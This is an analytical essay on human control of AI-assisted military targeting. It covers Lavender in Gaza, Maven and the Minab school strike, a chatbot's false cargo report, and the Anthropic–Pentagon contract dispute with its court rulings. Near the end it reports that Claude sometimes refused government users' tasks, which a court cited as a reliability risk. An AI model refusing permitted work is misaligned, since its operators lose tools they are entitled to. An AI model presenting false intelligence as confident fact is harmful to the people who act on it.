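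In Gaza, people chose the training examples, the threshold and how many civilian deaths to allow per strike, and changing these settings changed what the army did. B. recalled that when the limit fell from 15 civilians to five, attacks became very difficult, because officers could not bomb a house with the whole family inside. The limit later rose again. In November 2023 the military leadership began to require special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in strikes on low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat. Commanders who can raise and lower the limit are responsible for where they set it.

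But Wood's example also shows that such control guarantees little to anyone else. Suppose a colleague with a medical condition visits and becomes ill because the office is too cold. Wood holds that the thermostat was under control all along, and that the person who set it failed in a moral duty. Similarly, an army can fully control a targeting system and set it to accept 20 civilian deaths. Wood assumes that those who deploy the machine act in good faith and try to obey the law, since no rule would restrain people who did not. The argument can therefore establish who is responsible, but it does not protect people in Gaza if the limits are wrong.

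Some of the upstream decisions were also loosely controlled. One source told +972 Magazine that he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. Control in advance also works only if people inspect the results and revise the settings, which was Baum and Laux's condition. Eleven officers involved in choosing targets told Kingsley and colleagues that the military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, even when it reviewed a strike. Without a count, commanders could not tell whether their estimates of civilian harm were accurate.

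Schwarz (2021), in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, rejects the idea that technology is a neutral tool that only serves its user's purposes. Writing before the war in Gaza, and partly about American programmes such as Project Maven, Schwarz argues that AI targeting limits the operator's moral judgement in three ways. The machine works too fast for the operator to deliberate. The operator often cannot follow how it reached its result. And an interface that offers only a few options can get people into the habit of thinking about targets in the machine's terms.

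The officers' testimony supports much of this. B. felt he had "zero added value as a human" beyond his stamp of approval. He also said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that the machine's coldness "made it easier". He was right that grief can distort judgement, but if the machine made killing easier for the person meant to act as a restraint, part of the safeguard was lost.

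Human judgement can fail without AI. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading an American platoon in Afghanistan in 2009 and authorising fire after radio intercepts, snipers and machine-gunners all pointed to the same location. The location was wrong, and two American soldiers were wounded. Ramos had weighed several sources, and he immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own. An officer who checks only whether a voice is male has much less evidence to weigh and bears less responsibility.

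Schwarz's argument explains less about why the checks were so short. Habit played some part. B. said officers checked more carefully at first and relaxed as the machine kept proving right, which is a typical route to automation bias. But the army also dropped the requirement to look at the raw intelligence, and superiors demanded more targets. Other units kept listening for confirmation during the same war. Commanders could have prevented much of the rubber-stamping that the technology made easy.

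### Machine error and human policy

A., an intelligence officer who spoke to +972 Magazine, described a house with one Hamas operative and ten civilians inside. If the army bombed 100 such houses and had misidentified the target in ten of them, the strikes would kill 1,010 civilians: the ten wrongly listed people, 100 others in their homes, and 900 in the homes of real operatives. If a machine never misidentified anyone, 110 of them would survive, provided that the army did not bomb ten other houses instead. The other 900, or 89%, would still die because of the decision to bomb militants at home with their families.

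These numbers are hypothetical, and households and strikes varied. The overall death toll cannot settle the question either. Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026, according to *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026), but Kingsley and colleagues note that the ministry does not distinguish civilians from combatants. Even so, if most targets were real militants and most homes held several civilians, policy would account for most of the civilian deaths from these strikes.

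The example also leaves out errors in counting the people inside. The military often estimated how many residents remained in a building with a model based on phone use in the surrounding neighbourhood. The model was unreliable when the network failed or families crowded together. In November 2023 a strike on a house on the edge of Gaza City, which the military said was aimed at a tunnel, killed at least 42 of the 52 people inside, according to two survivors. Kingsley and colleagues found that the model would have estimated only a handful of occupants. From that month, American officers warned about the model's accuracy, and some Israeli analysts warned that better surveillance was needed. The longer the military kept using the model after such warnings, the less its errors could be considered accidental. The same is true of Lavender's 10% error rate, which the army knew about before it authorised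 the lists.

Ben Daniel argues that looking for mistakes misses AI's larger effect, which was to increase the scale of the bombing. In this account, Israel's leaders intended mass killing, and the software gave them the means by producing thousands of targets that officers could approve one at a time. The military denies any such intent. The increase in scale is clearer than the intent, as the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. But Ben Daniel also cites a report that when the chief of staff told Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets, Netanyahu replied that he didn't care about targets and wanted buildings brought down. If that report is right, a shortage of approved targets might not have limited the bombing for long.

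The order of events also points to policy. The rule that allowed 20 civilian deaths dates from the first afternoon of the war, about two weeks before the army reportedly approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists. According to +972 Magazine, commanders first decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, then turned to automation because their staff could not process so many people. That decision may have been easier because Unit 8200 already had a machine for the job. The army later stopped generating junior targets in large numbers, which the magazine's sources attributed to American pressure, the destruction of most homes and a wish to save bombs.

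## The Minab school strike and US targeting in the Iran war

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least one American cruise missile hit a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. Lavender had estimated who was a militant in Gaza, whereas the target in Minab was a fixed building. Public maps marked it as a school, but the American target database still listed it as part of a naval base, even though an analyst had noticed the school in 2019.

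### How the Maven Smart System works

American planners prepared the strikes on Iran with the Maven Smart System, decision-support software from the data company Palantir. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage for possible militant hideouts. Google was the project's first technology partner but left in 2018 after protests over its involvement, and Palantir replaced it, as Shabibi (2026) recounts in *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars.

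*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the current version of Maven works. The software combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. Commanders can use its built-in language model to help list targets of a certain kind, such as missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. For each target, Maven identifies the unit best placed to attack and suggests a line of attack and a weapon. The commander chooses a target and a plan by clicking on a screen. After the attack, Maven can go through the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

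Formally, a person stays in the loop. Admiral Brad Cooper heads US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) reports that he said AI had cut work that usually took hours or days to seconds, but that a human always made the final decision.

Keating (2026) reports in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that the military struck about 1,000 targets on the first day, an average of one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't measure how long anyone had to check a target, because many people worked at once and had prepared much of the list beforehand. The campaign stayed fast after the first day. Harding counts 5,500 strikes in the first 11 days, and Klare cites a White House figure of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. Hudson (2026) reports in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that Maven supported almost all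 of the strikes.

It is less clear how many of the first day's targets Maven proposed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the software suggested roughly 1,000. But Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the AI mostly helps identify unknown or moving targets. A fixed site like the Minab base would probably have come from a list the military had compiled over decades. Planners could have taken the site from that list and still used Maven to rank it and plan the attack.

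### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up between the building and the base, and the watchtowers were removed. The building also got three public entrances, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, adds that the school had had an online presence for years. But the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies target data to Central Command, still classified the building as military.

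The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019, seven years before the strike, recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the information never reached the commanders, who had the power over the outcome that the analyst lacked. The Decoder, drawing on a Los Angeles Times report, describes a database from the 1980s that still relies heavily on manual entry and whose replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the record.

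The Pentagon also keeps a no-strike list of protected sites such as schools and hospitals. In 2022 it adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm and assigned about 200 people to the work, roughly 30 of them at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Before a campaign, these staff were supposed to map where civilians were and update the no-strike list. Former personnel told ProPublica that about 90% of this effort disappeared under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who made "lethality" a priority. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, although the military refilled a handful of posts for the Iran campaign.

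These staff might have been best placed to find the school, since their job was to look for civilians, but a larger office would not necessarily have found it in time. Wes Bryant, who joined the centre in 2024 and lost his job in the cuts, told the news agency AP that when he worked there, people at the Pentagon already knew the no-strike list was out of date. The cuts then stopped work on updating it. Critics of the programme had argued that the laws of war and existing procedures already protected civilians, and that extra oversight could make commanders hesitate.

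CNN's Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that critical databases carried warnings that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. A human check had a good chance of working at this step, because commanders had been warned and could have ordered the intelligence rechecked.

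Rechecking the sites need not have taken long. If an analyst had spent half an hour on recent images and public maps for each of 1,000 sites, the work would have taken 500 hours, or one ten-hour day for 50 analysts. The half-hour is an assumption, and some sites would have needed much longer. But buildings can be checked well in advance, and former personnel told ProPublica that planning for a campaign like this would probably have started months earlier.

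The military has an optional step called target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this step for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it is still unclear whether vetting took place.

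Reviewers would also have looked at the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. According to Albergotti, if they noticed something odd, they would normally have asked for software that compares satellite images over time. Nobody outside the military seems to know whether they asked. The weakness of this procedure is that reviewers request the software for detecting changes only after they have already noticed one. A reviewer who had only old information had little reason to suspect that the building was no longer military.

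By the time of the final approval, a human had little chance of catching the error. Just Security reports that Central Command officers created the coordinates from the DIA's data without checking it against current images. Military lawyers also review targets, but a lawyer who read that the building was a naval facility would have considered it a lawful target, and a commander who saw only that label would have had no more reason to object. At that point, it would have been most useful to ask when someone had last checked the site.

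### The strike and the number of dead

Bombs began falling on Tehran at around 9:40 that morning. AP found that staff at the school phoned parents to ask them to collect their children. At 10:15, state media announced that schools across the country would close. The provincial governor said the Minab strike happened at about 10:45, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Just Security describes three impacts on the school compound, while AP could not establish how many munitions hit the school itself. The number matters for human control because, if several missiles arrived one after another, someone might have had time to see the result of the first and stop the rest. Just Security asks whether anyone reassessed the target between impacts, but there is no public answer.

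The death tolls differ as well. Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children, and puts the total between 157 and 168. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor counted 156, including 120 schoolchildren. AP gives the Iranian state media figure as 168 in total, but Cohen gives it as 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 in total. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported at least 175 deaths in March. Airwars' count of 157 is probably the most reliable minimum because it includes only victims identified by name.

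### The dispute over the cause

In March, former military officials and others who knew about parts of the campaign told Albergotti that the fault lay with people, pointing to the thousands of staff who gather intelligence and build target lists. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since it can take in far more information than the existing human-led process. Even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. Klare notes that officials also told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

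*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation from September that gave AI a larger role in the strike. Officials who had worked on an unpublished Pentagon review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI had all contributed. No civilian-harm official had reviewed the Minab site. Maven had cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected it to flag the old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not. Erfan's headline overstates this account, in which AI is one of several causes.

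Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. If Bloomberg's account is right, some staff relied on Maven for a check that Palantir did not consider its responsibility, and they showed automation bias by treating the absence of a warning as a sign that the target was sound.

The March and September accounts are compatible. People made the original error by leaving an old label in the database, and reliance on AI helps explain why nobody corrected it before the strike. Just Security says Maven may have "laundered" the old classification, making it look more certain than it was. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking only whether an AI mistook a school for a military target is too narrow, because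 the software is one part of a larger targeting system.

Militaries make such mistakes without AI. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because it relied on an outdated map. But without Maven, the US military would have struggled to plan 1,000 strikes for one day. It would have had to start with fewer targets or spend longer preparing, and either could have spared the school. Maven's speed may therefore have mattered more than any assessment it produced of the building.

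It remains unclear whether Maven recommended the school. In a March letter about AI targeting, quoted by Common Dreams, more than 120 Democratic members of Congress asked Hegseth whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it. Bloomberg later reported that Maven did recommend the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but the human decision did not protect the children because it was based on the wrong label.

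### The unpublished inquiry and the UN findings

The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by 23 October 2026, EconoTimes reported. Lawmakers say the investigating officer submitted a first version in April. A US official told Cohen that Central Command then needed more time because the failures went back years and involved many layers. After an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and give details.

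In May, Cooper conceded that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, Shalev writes. A preliminary military inquiry found American forces likely responsible, and experts identified fragments of a Tomahawk, a missile that no other country in the war is known to have. President Donald Trump first blamed Iran, and in the summer he told reporters that he didn't think the United States had done it.

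The secrecy also made it harder to prevent another mistake. DIA analysts almost always review all the relevant images and intelligence after a strike like this, but Cohen's sources said that this review had not begun by early July. They added that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned in interviews, although commanders still ordering strikes could have used it. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the usual review.

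In September, a fact-finding mission that reports to the UN Human Rights Council published its finding that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), the mission also concluded that the United States had targeted the school building intentionally, rather than hitting it by accident during an attack on the neighbouring base. This does not rule out the database error, since planners could have aimed at the building because they believed it was military.

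Just Security, writing before the UN report, doubted that anyone could be convicted of a war crime under the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, because a conviction would generally require intent and knowledge, not just negligence. It thought a charge of dereliction of duty under American military law was more realistic, if investigators could trace the failure to a specific person. It also doubted that commanders would be criminally responsible unless someone had specifically warned them about the misclassification. The warnings Cohen describes were about old intelligence in general, so they might not meet that standard.

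The Minab strike could easily produce a responsibility gap, since the analyst, the database staff, the reviewers, the lawyers, the commanders and Palantir each controlled only part of the process. But the reported warnings make the gap smaller. Commanders who bypassed the warnings had reason to think some of their information was wrong, and they could have postponed a strike or asked for new images. They can be morally responsible for taking the risk of acting on that information even if they did not know about the school.

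### A false report about a Chinese ship

In another incident during the Iran war, a human check worked, though only just. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that the American military had prepared to act against a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

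Armed personnel were getting ready to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air, when officials examined the report more closely and found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

The officials could trace the claim back to its origin, which someone who sees only a label on a target list cannot do. They were also deciding about one ship, and a conflict with China was possible, whereas the school was one of about 1,000 targets that day. That might explain the different outcomes, but CNN's account doesn't establish what made the officials look again.

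This success is weak evidence of how reliable such checks are. Estimating d, the share of errors that people catch, would require a count of the other false reports that got through, and nobody has published one. People also examined how the analyst had reached the conclusion only after several others had received the report and acted on it.

The report was in the standard format, which probably made this worse because military decision-makers are used to trusting such reports. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers failed to question their data long before AI, but that AI makes it much easier to feel confident and much harder to see where the data came from. A report that named the chatbot and linked each conclusion to its source would have been easier to check.

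### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Two incidents cannot show whether AI makes targeting more or less dangerous overall. Airwars tried to get closer to an answer with its records of alleged American strikes in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven's image recognition in December 2017. It compared the two years before with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results:

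| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The last row follows from the first two. At the earlier death toll per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The greater number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for about 19. Roughly two-thirds of the increase would have occurred even if the strikes had been as careful as before.

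These figures don't show that Maven caused either change. Shortly before it arrived, Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, the military had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised the number of deaths, even without AI.

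The data are also weak because the strikes are alleged, the death counts are minimums, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. A stronger study would compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules, but outsiders lack the information for this. Finding more targets was one of Maven's aims, so the rise in strikes is consistent with Maven having had an effect. The analysis does undermine any confident claim that Maven made strikes in Somalia safer, and Shabibi found no evidence that it reduced harm.

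Shabibi also describes an attack in Syria in 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of harm. Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but detecting a vehicle doesn't show whether the people inside are fighters.

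### Whether AI could make targeting safer

Still, there is a serious case for using AI to protect civilians. A machine can compare every site on a list with recent satellite images, maps and business directories, and unlike a person, it doesn't tire. The school in Minab was visible in all of these. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag discrepancies for people to review. Palantir makes a broader claim, telling Airwars and its publishing partner that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

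Albergotti compares military AI with driverless cars, which have caused some terrible accidents but, in his view, are safer than human drivers overall. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because a driverless car usually replaces a journey someone would have made anyway, while faster targeting can lead to more strikes. If software halved the share of wrong targets but tripled the number of strikes, wrong strikes would rise by half. Albergotti acknowledges this problem and warns that automation could cause deadly errors at scale.

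According to Military Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are old, but at the overall rates, Maven would misidentify 400 of 1,000 objects and the analysts 160. Reviewers would therefore have to catch at least 60% of Maven's errors, without adding any of their own, to match analysts working alone. In the mammography experiment, the inexperienced radiologists caught about 20% of the AI's errors.

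These figures measure how well Maven recognised objects in images. They predate the Iran war by about two years, and the software has changed since. They are also weak evidence of whether it could have found the school, since that required comparing a database entry with current images and public information. A system could be poor at detecting vehicles in fog and still be good at detecting that a building listed as naval has a playground.

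Central Command is pursuing this second use. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of software changes that the command worked on with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office after Minab. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts decide whether a building is civilian or military. The military also uses more public information and has strengthened its procedures for updating planned targets before a strike.

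These changes address the error at Minab more directly than requiring another signature would. But Maven still cannot correct the official database, so a person has to act on each alert and update the record. Otherwise the next planner may start from the same wrong label, much as happened after the analyst's note in 2019. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that old or incorrect intelligence could cause more deadly mistakes.

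The risk to civilians also depends on what commanders do when Maven raises no alert. If they add the software to the existing human checks, a false alarm takes some time to resolve, and a missed school leaves civilians no worse off than before. But if they use it to justify fewer analysts or faster approvals, each school it misses becomes more likely to stay on the target list. The military could measure how many it misses by adding known schools and hospitals to practice target lists and counting how many Maven and the human reviewers remove.

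## The contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

On 27 February 2026, the day before the war against Iran began, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In Gaza and Minab, the military decided how to use its software, but in this dispute the supplier wanted to rule out two uses in advance. The dispute was therefore about who has overall control of a machine that one organisation builds and another operates.

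### From the "any lawful use" demand to the removal order

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using a special version called Claude Gov and awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

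In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy in a memorandum that required an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services. The requirement appeared in a subsection whose title ended "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

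Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military contracts, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it.

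Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. Trump issued his order the next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, and gave the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out. Hegseth then announced the designation and said no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. He made the formal determination on 3 March. Days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days.

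The formal letter was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Amodei (2026) pointed out in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter covered only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts, so contractors could still use Claude for other customers. He also offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost during the transition, so that troops would not lose their tools in the middle of a war.

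### One exception about reliability, one about principle

Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) gives a different reason for each exception. The company opposed fully autonomous weapons because today's models are not reliable enough and would endanger soldiers and civilians. It opposed mass surveillance of Americans as a violation of fundamental rights.

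Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons is about harm from a model's mistakes. The company accepts that such weapons may one day be vital for defence. If a model made fewer deadly mistakes than human operators in realistic tests, the company's stated reason for objecting would no longer apply. Its objection to surveillance is mainly about harm from a model working as intended. A more accurate model would strengthen that objection, because the government could learn more about more people. Testing can't settle how much a government should know about its citizens, which is normally a question for legislatures and courts.

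The two reasons overlap a little. In emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, Amodei also raised a concern about reliability, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Some critics of autonomous weapons object in principle to machines deciding whom to kill, however accurate they are, but Anthropic did not base its case on that objection.

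Both exceptions are also narrower than they may sound. A ban on surveilling Americans doesn't protect people outside the United States, and a ban on fully autonomous weapons doesn't cover software that recommends targets for a person to approve. The weapons ban would not have stopped an army from using a system like Lavender or prevented the strike on the school in Minab, because a human formally made the decision in both cases.

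Anthropic could not have enforced either exception by itself, because the restrictions in its Pentagon terms were purely contractual. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, so it might never have found out if an official had broken the terms. It also could not change or shut down a model after delivering it. Of the four conditions of effective oversight, Anthropic may have had suitable intentions, but it lacked access to the facts and power over the outcome.

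### OpenAI's contract, clause by clause

Hours after Trump's order, Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract excerpts published with it state these limits less absolutely.

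They begin by letting the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", in line with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. This is essentially the term Anthropic had refused, though the clauses that follow limit it.

The next clause bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so it forbids only what another rule already forbids. Suppose Pentagon policy required a person to approve attacks on buildings but not the interception of incoming drones. OpenAI's model could not independently direct an attack on a building, but this clause would let it shoot down drones. If the Pentagon later dropped the requirement for buildings, the contractual limit would disappear too, unless the contract tied the limit to the older policy.

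OpenAI maintains that the contract holds the Pentagon to current policy even if that policy later changes, because it refers to the relevant laws and policies as they exist today. In the published excerpts, however, the only policy with a date is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons. The contract cites it in a sentence on testing that requires the military to verify, before deployment, that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems works as intended. The phrase "Department policy" has no date. The full contract may be clearer, but the published wording only partly supports OpenAI's reading.

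The limit on other high-stakes decisions likewise applies only if the same laws and policies already require a human decision-maker's approval.

For intelligence work, the original wording required the Pentagon to follow existing law when it handled private information, including the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches, and Executive Order 12333, which governs the intelligence agencies and which a president can amend. The wording also prohibited using the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which left room for monitoring under some constraint. It was unclear whether "private information" included personal data that the government can simply buy.

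The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* notes that the Defense Intelligence Agency bought location data on Americans without a warrant, with the approval of its lawyers. An agency could track people's movements and still comply with every law in the clause, as its own lawyers read them.

After widespread criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added two sentences to their agreement on 2 March. One prohibits intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". The other records the Pentagon's understanding that the prohibition covers deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with commercially acquired personal data. The additions improve the original agreement by addressing its most obvious gap.

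But much now depends on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". When an agency gathers foreigners' communications in bulk, it also picks up messages from Americans, and it can say that it never meant to monitor them. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept that such wording was a "get out of jail free card". Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would count it as "surveillance" if a model compiled dossiers on citizens from government and commercial databases. Neither Carson nor The Intercept is neutral, since Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds and The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright. Still, anyone can check their objections against the published excerpts, which don't define surveillance.

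OpenAI also says that, according to the Pentagon, intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) will not use its services without a new agreement, but the contract language OpenAI has published does not include that assurance. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, told The Intercept that only releasing the contract could clear up the matter. The additions of 2 March covered only surveillance and did not change the wording on weapons.

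OpenAI also relies on technical safeguards. It runs the model on cloud servers, applies filters that it can update, and has staff with security clearances working with the government. It argues that the model could not power a fully autonomous weapon because the model would have to run on the weapon itself. This is true only of weapons that must work without a connection, since a weapon with a reliable data link could take instructions from a model on a distant server.

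The filters may be the stronger protection. If they work as OpenAI describes, they give the company some of the knowledge and power that Anthropic lacked. OpenAI's statement that its personnel are "in the loop" is a weaker assurance than it sounds, because they are engineers and researchers who assist the government and help improve the system. Nothing published suggests that they approve each output before it takes effect.

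### Directive 3000.09 and the UN talks

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons. The 2023 edition, which OpenAI's contract cites, replaced the 2012 edition. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

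That phrase does not require a human in the loop. The directive leaves "appropriate" undefined, so the level can vary with the weapon, the target and the setting. A commander who decides where and when to launch a weapon, and against what kind of target, might satisfy the requirement even if nobody approves each attack. The weakness of this upstream control is that the commander must foresee what the weapon will encounter.

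The directive imposes serious procedural checks. Autonomous weapons must pass realistic tests, and senior officials must review many of them before development and again before use, though some defensive systems are exempt from the senior review. But the directive regulates fully autonomous weapons without banning them, and the Pentagon can revise it without asking Congress. OpenAI's clause, "where Department policy requires human control," is therefore a weaker limit than Anthropic's flat exclusion. It could allow autonomous weapons that Anthropic refused to support, provided they had passed every review.

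International law offers no firmer limit specific to autonomous weapons. States have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to work out elements of a possible agreement before the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The group needs consensus, so a few opposed states can block a text. Any text the conference approved would bind only the states that later joined it. For now, American limits on these weapons come from the general laws of war and the Pentagon's own policy.

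### Two courts on the supply-chain designation

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, and each led to a case in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August 2026. The law at issue there, Section 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin held that Anthropic did not meet this definition. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a proper chance to respond beforehand.

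The government's justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic provided evidence that it could not do this, and the government did not rebut it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin found this hard to reconcile with the government's conduct. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a contract, writing "I think we are very close here". In the following weeks, officials also discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos.

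The other designation, which only the federal appeals court in Washington can review, rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, decided on 25 September 2026. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, joined by Judge Neomi Rao.

The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to deny or disrupt its function. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique by a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains how much the ruling depended on the meaning of ordinary verbs. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant something. Neither definition requires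 a bad motive, and Katsas wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On this reading, Anthropic creates the risk by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, even though it does so openly and with good intentions.

The majority also pointed out that Claude had sometimes refused tasks from government users. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation abroad. Media reports in the court record linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. The majority thought these incidents gave the Pentagon reason to doubt that Claude would work when needed.

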